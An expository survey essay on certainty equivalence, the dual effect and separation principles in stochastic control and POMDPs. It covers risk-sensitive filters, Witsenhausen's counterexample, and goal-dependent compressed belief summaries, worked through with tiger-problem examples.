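*Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) includes a model simple enough to work by hand. A controller chooses a number u and then sees θu plus noise of variance 1, where θ is unknown. Suppose it has two attempts to match θ and wants to minimize the total squared error. If θ has mean 0 and variance 4, the certainty-equivalent choice is 0. The controller then sees only noise and learns nothing, so its expected squared error is 4 on each attempt, or 8 in total. If it first chooses 0.87, the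 expected squared error on that attempt is 4.75, but the observation cuts the variance of θ to 1. The expected squared error on the second attempt is then 1, for a total of 5.75.

Bar-Shalom and Tse's main 1974 theorem covers linear systems with quadratic costs and any kind of measurement. It states that certainty equivalence holds for every choice of cost weights if and only if past controls do not affect the conditional variance of the estimation error. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) points out that sensor noise that depends on the system's state is enough to violate this condition.

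In *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, Derpich and Yüksel (2022) confirmed the half of the theorem that says the absence of a dual effect guarantees certainty equivalence, but they found an error in the proof of the converse and gave a counterexample. In the counterexample, the sensor reports nothing at odd steps and only the sign of the state at even steps. At the first step the estimate is zero, so the certainty-equivalent control is zero. Any other control would push the next state away from zero, making its sign easier to predict and therefore less informative. Zero is therefore also the best control for learning, so certainty equivalence holds even though the control has a dual effect.

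Wang and colleagues look at the future cost instead of the variance. They show that the certainty-equivalent input can remain the best choice at a given step, even when inputs affect the uncertainty, as long as the expected future cost doesn't depend on the current input. If the controller in the example above faced a future cost of θ² that it couldn't influence, learning about θ would not change the expected cost, so the controller would have no reason to explore. A controller's goal therefore affects whether it should seek information, but not what it would learn from a given reading.

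### Three properties and one word

By the early 1970s engineers were using the word "separation" for a family of results. Hans Witsenhausen tried to organize them in a 1971 survey, and noted how widely they varied with the assumptions about linearity, cost, information and noise. Much of the confusion since then disappears if we distinguish three properties, listed in the table so that each implies the one below it.

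| Property | What an optimal controller can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty equivalence | treat the best estimate as the true state | the LQG problem |
| Control through a point estimate | base its action on the best estimate alone, by some other rule if necessary | the helmsman passing a reef |
| Belief separation | base its action on the whole belief | the tiger problem |

A controller that treats the best estimate as the truth uses only the estimate, and a controller that uses only the estimate uses only the belief, since the estimate can be computed from it. Neither converse is true. The helmsman can act on the best estimate alone but shouldn't treat it as the truth. In the tiger problem, the agent needs more than the best estimate. "Left" is the best estimate after one growl and after three, but the agent with a penalty of 100 should listen after the first and open a door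 after the third if that is its last decision.

Derpich and Yüksel use "separation" to mean control through the conditional mean, with certainty equivalence as a special case. The tiger problem has no separation in this sense, and its states, "left" and "right", don't even have a mean. Some lecturers therefore tell students that finite-state problems have "no separation principle", while explaining that the controller must work with the whole distribution. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* uses "separation principle" to mean that a controller can be divided into a filter and a map from beliefs to actions, and concludes that very general models satisfy it. The two accounts define the term differently but give the same method for building an optimal controller.

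Recent work still uses "separation" in both senses. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025) states that the dual effect "destroys separation", but its method optimises over beliefs, which is valid only because belief separation still holds.

*Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) uses "separation principle" to mean certainty equivalence. It studies systems in which the control affects the measurements, including one where a control input adds to the cost but doesn't move the state. A certainty-equivalent controller never uses that input, just as its counterpart in the tiger problem never listens, and in effect it follows a fixed sequence of actions. In some cases the certainty-equivalent control was a local maximum of the cost, so any small change would have lowered the cost. These results count against reducing the filter's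 output to a single guess, but not against a goal-independent filter.

The term "certainty equivalence" has had more than one meaning. In *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, van de Water and Willems (1981) showed that the usual method, which replaces every random quantity with its mean, gives different results depending on how the engineer writes the equations. Suppose the next state is ax + bu, where x is the current state and u is the control. The aim is to bring the next state to zero, and a is equally likely to be 1 or 9. The mean of a is 5, so the control should cancel 5x. An engineer who writes a as c², with c equal to 1 or 3, replaces c with its mean of 2 and cancels 4x. The system is the same, but only the first control is optimal. Van de Water and Willems avoided the problem by averaging the controls that would be best if the random quantities were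 known. Their definition requires actions that can be averaged, so it does not apply to a choice between two doors.

### How much certainty equivalence can lose

A policy that isn't optimal may still be good enough, and acting on an estimate of the state takes far less computation than planning over beliefs. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, calculated how much performance an agent can lose this way. Their agent finds the optimal policy for a version of the problem in which it can see the state, then applies that policy to an estimate of the state. This version keeps the problem's randomness, while the classical definition of certainty equivalence uses a deterministic version. The estimate can come from any method.

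The result applies to problems with a finite number of decisions, bounded costs and a defined distance between states. It also requires that an optimal policy exist when the state is visible. The main assumption is smoothness, which means that if two states are close, each action must cost nearly the same in both and lead to nearly the same distribution over next states. The error η is the expected distance between the estimate and the true state after the worst possible history. For a given history, the expected distance is the same under every policy.

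The one-decision case shows where the bound comes from. Suppose that moving the state by a distance d changes the cost of any action by at most K × d. The agent picks the action with the lowest cost at the estimated state. That action's expected cost may be up to Kη higher than its cost at the estimated state, and the best alternative's may be up to Kη lower, so the agent loses at most 2Kη. With more decisions, the bound adds similar terms for each later cost, and further terms for errors in predicting the next state. These prediction terms are larger when the long-run cost changes steeply from one state to another.

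In one of their examples, an instrument's reading is never further than r from the true state, and the agent uses the latest reading as its estimate. If costs and transitions change with the state at bounded rates, the agent loses at most 2rM, where M depends on those bounds and on the number of decisions left. The loss is therefore zero when the instrument is perfect.

The tiger problem technically satisfies the assumptions, but the bound is of little use there. If we set the distance between "left" and "right" at 1, changing the state changes the reward for opening a door by 110. At a belief of 0.5 the estimate is wrong half the time, so with one decision left the bound is 2 × 110 × 0.5, or 110. The actual loss is 44, the difference between −45 for opening a door and −1 for listening. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that certainty-equivalent policies are unsuitable when the agent can give up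 some reward to find out the state, because a policy designed for a visible state never does this.

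## From the late 1960s: problems in which the belief is not enough

An agent that acts on a single best guess can do badly even when the full belief contains everything it needs to act optimally. In other problems, the full belief leaves out something the agent needs. The proof of the belief theorem assumes a single agent that remembers its whole history, knows the cost function, and minimises an expected sum of costs, each of which depends only on the current hidden state and the action. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 how much can change when there are two agents, and control theorists began to study other kinds of total cost a few years later. A larger or different summary usually supplies what the belief leaves out, but the agent may need to know the cost function to compute it.

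### When the agent dislikes risk

An agent that minimises the expected sum of its costs can ignore those it has already incurred, because they add the same amount to the expected total for every action, even if the agent doesn't know the amount. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) attributes the sufficiency of the belief to this property, the linearity of expectation.

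An agent that dislikes risk might instead minimise the expected value of exp(γ × total cost), where γ is a positive number that sets how strongly it dislikes risk. The exponential makes one very bad outcome count for more than several moderately bad ones. It also turns a sum of past and future costs into a product:

exp(γ(past + future)) = exp(γ × past) × exp(γ × future)

If past and future costs both depend on the hidden state, the agent has to give extra weight to future costs in the states where its past costs may have been high.

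Suppose there are two equally likely states, A and B. The agent has already paid 1 if the state is A and nothing if it is B, but it did not see the payment. It now has one decision left. Action x costs 1 in A and 0 in B, and action y costs 0 in A and 1 in B. With γ = 1, the figures are:

| Action | Total cost in A | Total cost in B | Expected total | Expected exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
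| x | 2 | 0 | 1 | (e² + 1)/2 ≈ 4.19 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 1 | e ≈ 2.72 |

The expected totals tie, but the risk-averse agent should choose y. If the past cost had fallen in B instead, the last column would be reversed and the agent should choose x. Its belief is one half for each state in both cases, so no rule that uses only the belief can choose correctly in both.

The agent can solve this by carrying a reweighted belief q, which it updates with a modified filter:

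q′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) exp(γ c(s, a)) q(s)

The exponential factor is the only difference from the ordinary filter. In the example, it multiplies the weight on A by e, so q is 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. With these weights, the expected exponential of the remaining cost is 2.26 for x and 1.46 for y, which ranks the actions correctly. Baras and James (1994), in *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines*, derived an update of this kind for systems with finitely many states.

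James, Baras and Elliott (1994), in *Risk-Sensitive Control and Dynamic Games for Partially Observed Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, did the same for a class of nonlinear systems with continuous states. When there is no cost until the final step, their update reduces to the ordinary filter. They still call the optimal policy "separated" because it is a function of the summary, so separation in their sense allows the filter to depend on the goal.

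The agent should not bet according to the reweighted belief q, because the chance of A in the example is still one half. Nor does q alone determine the true belief. An agent that is 73% sure of A and has paid the same amount in both states has the same q and should act in the same way. A network could therefore be optimal for a risk-averse goal without containing the belief, so even presence, the weakest of the three claims about networks, could fail.

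Risk aversion does not always change the filter. In the tiger problem, listening has a reward of −1 wherever the tiger is, so the exponential multiplies both weights by the same factor, which rescaling removes. Risk-averse and risk-neutral agents therefore have the same belief after each growl, but they need different amounts of evidence before opening a door. With γ = 0.1 and one decision left, a risk-averse agent opens a door only if it is more than 99.997% sure that the door is safe. This takes six more growls from one side than from the other, compared with two more for a risk-neutral agent.

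Control theorists had already studied exponential costs in linear systems. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, showed that when the cost is the exponential of a quadratic, the best rule is still linear. Unlike the LQG rule, however, it depends on the size of the disturbances, so certainty equivalence fails. Whittle (1981) generalised Jacobson's work and found that modified forms of certainty equivalence and the separation theorem still hold, with a version of the Kalman filter producing the estimate.

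The estimate has to change because the reweighting moves the mean of the belief. Suppose the belief about a state x is a bell curve with mean 2 and variance 1, and the agent has just incurred an unseen cost of x²/4. With γ = 1, the reweighted belief is a bell curve with mean 4 and variance 2. If the cost had been x²/8, the mean would be 2.67. An ordinary Kalman filter would leave the mean at 2 in both cases.

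### Keeping track of what the agent has paid

*Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2015) covers agents that minimise the expected value of U(total cost) for any continuous, increasing function U. The agent keeps a joint distribution over the hidden state and the total cost so far. In the example with A and B, this distribution assigns probability one half to "A, with cost 1" and one half to "B, with cost 0". If costs are discounted, the agent also needs to know how much discount applies at the current step.

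The update for this joint distribution uses the cost function c but not U. Two agents with the same costs but different attitudes to risk can therefore share a filter, and each can apply its own U when it chooses an action. When U is exponential, the joint distribution can be reduced to the reweighted belief q, which is much smaller. But γ then enters the filter, so agents with different risk aversion can no longer share it. Bäuerle and Rieder found only a slight simplification when U is a power function.

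If the cost doesn't depend on the hidden state, the agent always knows its total cost so far and needs only that total and the ordinary belief. The total can matter even when nothing is hidden. For example, a traveller who wants to keep a trip under 100 euros should choose differently after spending 95 than after spending 20, even in the same town on the same day.

*Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* discusses other ways of handling risk, called risk measures, which assign a single number to a whole distribution of costs. For some of these, the current state is enough when the agent can see it, but the belief does not appear to be enough when the state is hidden.

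Baras and James also considered an agent that prepares for the worst case. It treats the disturbances as the moves of an opponent who is penalized for large ones. For each hidden state, the agent records the highest possible value of the cost so far minus the penalties for the disturbances that would explain its readings. In the example with A and B, if there are no disturbances, the record is 1 for A and 0 for B. The worst total is then 2 for x and 1 for y, so this agent also chooses y. Its filter takes a maximum where the ordinary filter takes a sum, and it adds the cost at every step.

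### Goals that depend on the path

A goal may also depend on something the hidden states leave out. Suppose the agent in the four-square corridor will receive 10 if it has ever stood on the first square. After one move east without seeing the goal, its belief is, as before, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for the first, second and fourth squares. If it is now on the second square, it must have come from the first, so the probability that it has stood on the first square is 0.10 + 0.45, or 0.55.

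A second agent has just arrived in the corridor. It has the same belief about its position as the first, but the probability that it has stood on the first square is only 0.10. If someone offers to carry each agent to the first square for a fee of 5, the first agent should refuse, because the trip would raise its expected reward by only 4.5. The second should accept, because its expected reward would rise by 9.

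We can fix this by adding to the hidden state a flag that turns on when the agent stands on the first square and stays on. The ordinary filter works on this enlarged state, and the belief is again enough. Bäuerle and Rieder use the same method in their joint distribution, with the accumulated cost in place of the flag.

The filter for the enlarged state doesn't contain the reward of 10, but the goal determined which flag to add. An agent rewarded for visiting the second square would need a different flag. Adding a flag for every square gives 32 possible combinations of position and flags, because the flag for the current square is always up. These combinations are enough for any goal about which squares the agent has visited, but not for a goal about the order of its visits.

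An agent could avoid choosing by keeping a probability for every possible sequence of states. It can compute these probabilities from T, O and the starting probabilities, and they are sufficient for any goal that depends on the states, observations and actions, including the risk-averse ones. But the number of sequences grows with every step. In practice, then, the belief is independent of the goal only if the list of states is detailed enough for all the goals under consideration. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* argues that what counts as a state depends on the goal, and this condition makes that argument more exact.

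A researcher who tests a network also has to choose a list of states. With a probe for the current square, the researcher might find the same belief in two networks trained on different goals, even though only one stores whether it has been to the first square.

### When the reward is evidence

An agent that sees its rewards can learn about the hidden state from them, as in Izadi and Precup's modified filter. If the probability of reward r depends on the state and the action, the update becomes

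b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) P(r | s, a) b(s)

A new reward function can therefore require a new filter even if T and O stay the same. Suppose that listening in the tiger problem gives a visible reward of either −1 or −2. The reward is −1 with probability 0.8 when the tiger is on the left and 0.2 when it is on the right. A growl from the left followed by a reward of −1 raises the belief in "left" from 0.5 to 0.958. If the designer swaps the two probabilities, the same growl and reward raise it only to 0.586.

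The factor P(r | s, a) appears in this update where the exponential appears in the risk-averse one, but here the result is still a true probability. The reward is one more observation, so the filter still doesn't depend on what the agent wants.

In an experiment, though, a designer who changes a network's reward usually changes both the signal and the goal. If the network receives its past rewards as inputs, two networks with different goals may need different filters, so a difference between their filters would not show that the goal had distorted either network's beliefs. If the reward only affects training and is not an input, the network can't use it as evidence during an episode.

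The risk-averse example depended on the agent not seeing the costs it had incurred. If it had seen a past cost of 1, it would have known that the state was A and could have chosen y at no further cost.

### When the agent doesn't know its goal

The theorem lets the agent compute the expected cost of any action from its belief, but only if the cost function is known. In *Risk Filtering and Risk-Averse Control of Markovian Systems Subject to Model Uncertainty* (2022), costs depend on an unknown parameter, so even an agent that sees the state and its own action doesn't know what cost it has just incurred.

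Bäuerle and Rieder give the example of someone selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller pays an unseen cost for each one rejected. One unknown parameter affects both this cost and the distribution of offers, so each offer is evidence about the cost as well as about later offers. The lowest price worth accepting depends on the joint distribution of the parameter and the cost so far.

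The usual remedy is to make the unknown parameter part of the hidden state. Separate beliefs about the world and the goal are not enough in general. Suppose an agent with one decision left is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and thinks the penalty for opening its door is equally likely to be 100 or 5. If the two questions are unrelated, the expected penalty is 52.5, and opening the right door has an expected reward of

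0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 52.5 = 0.625

This is better than −1 for listening. But suppose the penalty is always 100 when the tiger is on the right. The agent's separate beliefs about the tiger's position and the penalty can stay the same, since a penalty of 100 can still have an overall probability of one half. The expected reward for opening the right door is then 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5, so the agent should listen.

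A network given an ambiguous instruction may face a problem of this kind. It could satisfy the common-rule claim by using the same filter for every user, but part of its belief would still be about what the user wants. A researcher would need to distinguish a belief about the goal from a belief altered by the goal.

### Several decision makers

Witsenhausen's counterexample has two controllers that share a cost but have different information. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) describes the standard version. The first controller sees a state drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and can move it by any amount u at a cost of k²u². The second controller estimates the new state from a reading with noise of variance 1, and the squared error of its estimate is added to the shared cost.

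Witsenhausen's problem has a linear system, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, as does the LQG problem, where linear rules are optimal. According to *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016), it was the first demonstration that a team problem of this type can have a nonlinear solution.

Witsenhausen's original figures were σ = 5 and k = 0.2, for which the best pair of linear rules has an expected cost of about 0.96. The first controller can do better by moving the state to +5 or −5, whichever has the same sign, at an average cost of about 0.40. This action works as a message, because the second controller can then tell from its reading, almost without error, which of the two values the state has. The total expected cost is therefore also about 0.40.

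This changes how the second controller should interpret its reading. Suppose the reading is 1. If the first controller leaves the state alone, the best estimate is 0.96. If it always moves the state to +5 or −5, the best estimate is almost exactly 5. The second controller's belief therefore depends on the first controller's policy, which the team chose to suit the cost.

Lu and Li claim in a preprint to settle when linear rules are optimal. If σ is 1/2 or less, they are optimal for every k. For larger σ, they are optimal only when k is at or above a threshold, which is about 1.98 for σ = 5 by their formula. At or above that threshold with σ = 5, the first controller hardly moves the state. Below the threshold, every optimal rule for the first controller is nonlinear and lies outside a broad class of well-behaved functions that includes anything made of finitely many polynomial pieces. Their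 numerical searches at 192 settings found 39 improvements on the best linear rules, all below the predicted threshold. So with σ = 5, raising k from 0.2 to 2 would mean that the second controller needed a different filter, even though the range of starting states and the noise in its reading stayed the same.

The result doesn't depend on Gaussian noise. In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) studied one variant with bounded noise and another with an adversary. They found that nonlinear rules could beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor in both. They also argued that the main difficulty remains when the controllers have a separate channel for communication.

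A single agent's policy cancels out of its belief, but here the first controller's policy does not cancel, because its choice depends on a state that the second controller never saw. Malikopoulos (2023), in *Combining Learning and Control in Linear Systems*, proves that the summary in his framework doesn't depend on the control policy. He relates this to an earlier theorem for systems with a controller that has perfect recall and a classical information structure, in which each decision maker knows everything that earlier ones knew. An agent with limited memory has a similar problem with its own past actions, because it may have forgotten why it took them.

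### What common information restores

Two agents facing the tiger's doors make a simpler example. The first hears a growl that the second can't hear, then knocks on one of the doors, which both can see. Before the knock, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.5. What the second agent should conclude from a knock on the left depends on the first agent's rule:

| First agent's rule | Belief in "left" after a knock on the left |
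| --- | --- |
| knock on the door the growl came from | 0.85 |
| always knock on the left | 0.5 |
| knock on the other door | 0.15 |

If knocking carries no penalty, the agents can benefit from a rule that makes the first agent's knock informative. If knocking on the right carries a large enough penalty, the first agent should always knock on the left, so the second agent learns nothing from the knock.

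Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, found a way to keep costs out of the filter in problems like this. They imagine a coordinator that sees only the information all the agents share. It gives each agent a prescription, a rule that turns the agent's private information into an action. The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP. The hidden state is the state of the world together with all the agents' private information, the actions are the prescriptions, and the observations are whatever the agents newly share.

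The coordinator's filter computes the new common belief from the old one, the prescriptions and the newly shared information. It doesn't use the cost function. In the example, the rule in the left-hand column and a knock on the left determine the belief, whatever the agents want. No real coordinator is needed, because each agent can do the same calculation from the shared information and then apply its own prescription.

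So the approach restores a goal-independent filter, but only if the filter's inputs include the rules the agents were following. A record of their actions is not enough, because the common belief given the shared information also depends on those rules. A network trained with partners may see their actions without knowing their rules. If the whole team is retrained on a new goal, the partners' rules may change, and the same action may then support a different conclusion.

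Each agent can safely act on the common belief and its private information only if its partners do the same. Nayyar and colleagues point out that if one agent's policy uses the full shared history, another may need that history to predict what the first will do.

The approach can make the search for a policy much easier. In an example from the same paper, two agents each see one common bit and one private bit, then choose between two actions. Each has 16 possible rules, so a direct search has to compare 256 pairs. A coordinator can treat the two values of the common bit separately and compare 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, or 32 in total.

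However, the number of possible prescriptions grows very quickly with the amount of private information. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) describes the approach as suitable for a subclass of decentralised problems. In Witsenhausen's problem the controllers share no information, so the coordinator would have to choose the first controller's entire rule at once, which was the original difficulty.

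| Assumption | What goes wrong without it | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent minimises an expected sum of costs | The best action can depend on past costs in each hidden state | Track the state and accumulated cost together, or reweight the belief if the criterion is exponential |
| The listed states include everything the goal depends on | Agents with the same belief can need different actions | Add the missing facts to the state |
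| Rewards give no extra evidence about the state | A new reward function can require a new filter | Treat the reward as an observation |
| The agent knows the cost function | It can't compute expected costs from a belief about the world alone | Add the unknown part of the cost function to the state |
| There is one decision maker, with perfect recall | The right belief can depend on policies chosen to suit the cost | For teams that share information, use a common belief with prescriptions as actions |

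## From 2001: smaller summaries that depend on the goal

The belief gives an agent enough information to minimise an expected sum of losses, but often more than it needs. A doctor who would give the same drug for any of ten infections doesn't need a separate probability for each. From about 2001, AI researchers worked out how much an agent can leave out of its summary and still act well. The answer usually depends on the goal, so an agent that saves memory this way may have to give up the goal-independent filter.

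### How much the tiger problem requires an agent to remember

Suppose the agent in the one-episode tiger problem can listen as often as it likes, for a reward of −1 each time, and does not discount later rewards. Because the two sides are symmetric and the net count of growls determines the belief, the best rule is to listen until one side has n more growls than the other, for some number n, and then open the door on the side with fewer.

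The net count of growls is a random walk that moves towards the tiger's true side with probability 0.85. Each growl in one side's lead multiplies the odds that the tiger is there by 0.85/0.15, or 5.67, so an agent that opens a door when the lead reaches n picks the safe one with probability P = 5.67ⁿ/(1 + 5.67ⁿ). The walk moves an average of 0.7 towards the true side per growl and n(2P − 1) in total, so the agent listens n(2P − 1)/0.7 times on average.

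| Lead required | Chance of opening the safe door | Average number of growls | Expected reward, penalty 100 | Expected reward, penalty 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.850 | 1 | −7.50 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.68 | 3.99 | **6.41** |
| 3 | 0.995 | 4.24 | **5.16** | 5.60 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 5.70 | 4.19 | 4.27 |

The best lead is 3 when the penalty is 100 and 2 when it is 20. It rises from 2 to 3 at a penalty of about 53, and from 3 to 4 at about 316. While listening, an agent facing the penalty of 100 must distinguish five net counts, from −2 to 2, and an agent facing the penalty of 20 must distinguish only three, from −1 to 1. A five-value counter for the first agent and a three-value counter for the second therefore work as well as the full belief, which can take infinitely many values if the agent keeps listening.

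The saving is smaller than it sounds, because the counter carries the same information as the belief on the histories that these agents meet. The two differ only on histories that the policy never produces. Suppose the doors jam and the agent hears five growls from the left and then three from the right. The true net count is 2, which gives a belief of 0.970 that the tiger is on the left. A counter that stops at 3 would read 0, and one that stops at 2 would read −1, which favours the wrong side. A researcher who probed two such networks only on their own histories would find the belief in both.

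The memory an agent needs also depends on its sensors. In the original tiger problem, with resets and discounting, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the lead in growls from one side required before opening a door rises from two to five when the growls are 65% reliable instead of 85%. They knew of no general limit on the size of the optimal graph for a problem of a given size. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (1999) fixed the number of nodes and looked for the best graph of that size. Their algorithms handle large problems well, but their running time rises quickly as the graph grows, so they suit large problems in which a simple policy is nearly optimal.

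### Keeping only what affects reward

Poupart and Boutilier (2000), in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, argued that an engineer who shrinks the belief should measure the expected loss of reward rather than the distance between the true belief and the approximate one. In the tiger problem with one decision left and a penalty of 5, an agent that mistakes a belief of 0.60 for 0.99 loses no expected reward, because it opens the same door either way. With a penalty of 100, mistaking 0.89 for 0.91 makes it open a door it should leave shut, which lowers its expected reward by 1.1.

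Two years later Poupart and Boutilier (2002), in *Value-Directed Compression of POMDPs*, showed how to find the parts of the belief that can affect reward. Their method works on vectors with one number for each hidden state, and it starts with the reward vector, or with one reward vector per action. For an action a and an observation o, it turns a vector v into a new one:

(Mₐₒ v)(s) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) O(o | s′) v(s′)

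If v gives the value of each state at the next step, the new vector gives the expected value from each current state, counting only the cases in which the agent observes o. The engineer applies this step for every action and observation, keeps each result that is not a weighted sum of the vectors already found, and stops when there are no more to keep. The vectors found form a basis for the smallest subspace that contains the reward vectors and is closed under the dynamics.

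For each vector v that the engineer has kept, the agent stores the number Σₛ v(s) b(s). These numbers determine the current expected reward. Together with the next action and observation, they also determine their own next values, up to a common scale. They give the value of every plan too, because Smallwood and Sondik's method builds the payoffs α from the reward vectors by the same steps. The agent never stores more of these numbers than there are hidden states.

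For example, the tiger problem could include a lamp in a locked cellar, with a switch the agent can flip for a reward of −1. Nothing the agent hears depends on the lamp. There are now four hidden states, given by the tiger's side and the lamp's setting: left and on, left and off, right and on, right and off. In that order, the reward vector for opening the right door is (10, 10, −100, −100). Hearing a growl from the left multiplies the first two entries by 0.85 and the last two by 0.15, and flipping the switch swaps "on" with "off". Both steps leave the entries for "on" and "off" equal. Every vector is therefore a combination of (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so the agent keeps only the total probability of each side and no information about the lamp.

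If the agent receives an extra 10 for opening the safe door while the lamp is on, the vector for the right door becomes (20, 10, −100, −100), and the procedure doesn't stop until it has four vectors, which is the full belief. T and O have not changed. An agent that might receive either goal would have to keep track of the lamp, and theorems from 2021 onwards build on that idea.

Poupart and Boutilier tried the method on the coffee problem, a small test problem with 32 hidden states, and reduced the belief from 32 dimensions to 7 without any loss. They also argued that a problem with randomly chosen transitions and rewards would almost never allow such a reduction. Real problems allow it because of their structure, such as variables that don't influence one another.

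The method can also keep information that an optimal agent would ignore. This happens with the original rewards if the agent doesn't know whether the lamp is on and can sometimes hear it hum. The subspace has to be closed under each observation separately, and a hum is more likely in some states than in others, so the subspace again includes information about the lamp. The compression keeps this information because it preserves the value of every plan, even a foolish one such as "open the right door if you hear a hum and the left door otherwise". That plan's value depends on the lamp, but an agent doesn't need to evaluate the plan to act well.

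### Summaries made of predictions

Both the belief and its compressed form require a list of the hidden states in advance. Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, proposed a summary made up of the probabilities of future observations given particular future actions, with no reference to hidden states. They suggested that such a summary might be easier to learn than a belief, because an agent can check its predictions against what it later observes.

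In the tiger problem a single prediction is enough. Let p be the probability that the next growl comes from the left, which is 0.15 + 0.7b when the belief in "left" is b. The agent can update p without computing b. The chance of hearing a growl from the left and then one from the right is 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275, wherever the tiger is, and the reverse order has the same chance. So

after a growl from the left, p′ = 1 − 0.1275/p

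after a growl from the right, p′ = 0.1275/(1 − p)

If p starts at 0.5, two growls from the left raise it to 0.745 and then to 0.829, which correspond to beliefs of 0.85 and 0.970. Someone who had only recordings of growls could estimate 0.1275 from them and run this update without knowing there was a tiger.

Littman and colleagues proved that every prediction can be computed as a weighted sum of a fixed set of predictions, and that this set never needs to be larger than the number of states in the smallest equivalent POMDP. The construction resembles the one for value-directed compression, as Poupart and Boutilier point out. It starts with a vector of ones instead of the rewards. The first step gives the probability of each observation in each state, and later steps give the probabilities of longer sequences. Because it doesn't use the rewards, the summary doesn't depend on the goal.

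For the same reason, it can miss something the agent needs, such as the state of the silent lamp that adds 10 to the reward. "Left and on" and "left and off" give identical observations for any sequence of actions, but opening the right door yields 20 in the first and 10 in the second. An agent that knows the lamp is off at the start should flip the switch once and then listen to the growls. If the agent's only memory is its prediction about growls, flipping the switch doesn't change that memory, so under a fixed rule with no randomness the agent either never touches the switch or keeps flipping it forever.

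Treating the reward as another observation fixes this, because the predictions then include the size of the final reward. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, remark that research on reinforcement learning in POMDPs usually makes this assumption without stating it. Under this assumption, the summary depends on the reward function, as it does in a filter that uses rewards as evidence, and the learner has to observe its rewards, at least during training.

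### Two conditions for a sufficient summary

How small can a summary be if the agent only wants to act optimally? Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give two conditions that are together enough. Call the history h, the summary z and the action a. The summary is an information state if, for every history and action,

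1. E[reward | h, a] = E[reward | z, a]
2. P(next z | h, a) = P(next z | z, a)

The first condition means the full history gives no better estimate of the immediate reward than the summary does. The second means the full history gives no better forecast of the next summary. Under these conditions, the backward induction for beliefs works unchanged with z in place of b.

The reward appears only in the first condition, which is the one that forces the agent to remember anything. A summary that never changes satisfies the second condition perfectly, because a constant can be forecast without error. Once the summary includes a fact that bears on the reward, the second condition adds whatever helps to forecast that fact, and so on. The belief satisfies both conditions for any reward that depends on the hidden state and the action, but a smaller summary may satisfy them for only some goals.

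The second condition does not require the agent to predict its observations. If the problem includes a humming lamp that doesn't affect reward, the probability that the tiger is on the left is still an information state by itself, even though it doesn't help predict the next hum. Subramanian and colleagues give a similar example and connect it with the "noisy TV problem", in which part of what the agent sees doesn't affect its reward. They also offer a stricter pair of conditions that can replace the second and is often easier to check. The agent must be able to update its summary step by step and predict its next observation. A summary that meets these conditions would have to include the lamp.

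| Must the summary keep track of the lamp? | Silent, no effect on reward | Silent, adds to reward | Audible, no effect on reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief over all four states | yes | yes | yes |
| Value-directed compression | no | yes | yes |
| Predictive state, without rewards | no | no | yes |
| Information state | no | yes | no |

Some small summaries work for a whole family of goals. For example, the machine operator's record of the last known condition and how long ago it was known is an information state whatever inspections and repairs cost. Other summaries can stop being sufficient when the goal changes. If the state is a number s, and both the dynamics and the rewards are symmetric between s and −s, an agent needs only the absolute value of s. If a new reward favoured positive numbers, the agent would need the sign too.

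### How much an approximate summary can lose

A learned summary will seldom satisfy the two conditions exactly. Subramanian and colleagues therefore allow an error of up to ε in the expected reward and up to δ in the forecast of the next summary. Suppose an agent plans as if its approximate summary were exact, and let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts for γ times as much. Sinha and Mahajan state the bound on what it loses, compared with the best policy that uses the full history, as

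loss ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) × [ε + γ δ ρ(V)]

Here V is the value function the agent computes from its summary, and ρ(V) measures how much V varies. If δ is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, ρ(V) is half the gap between the highest and lowest values of V. When γ is 0.95, the factor in front is 40, so an error of 0.1 in the expected reward at every step could lower the agent's expected total discounted reward by up to 4.

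The goal enters this bound through ε, the error about reward, and through ρ(V), which multiplies δ, the error about probabilities. Because of ρ(V), a poor forecast does little harm if it confuses summaries that are worth about the same. Poupart and Boutilier's earlier bound for compressed beliefs has similar terms. They gave the forecasting error much more weight than the reward error because it can compound from step to step, and they suspected that their bound greatly overstated the loss.

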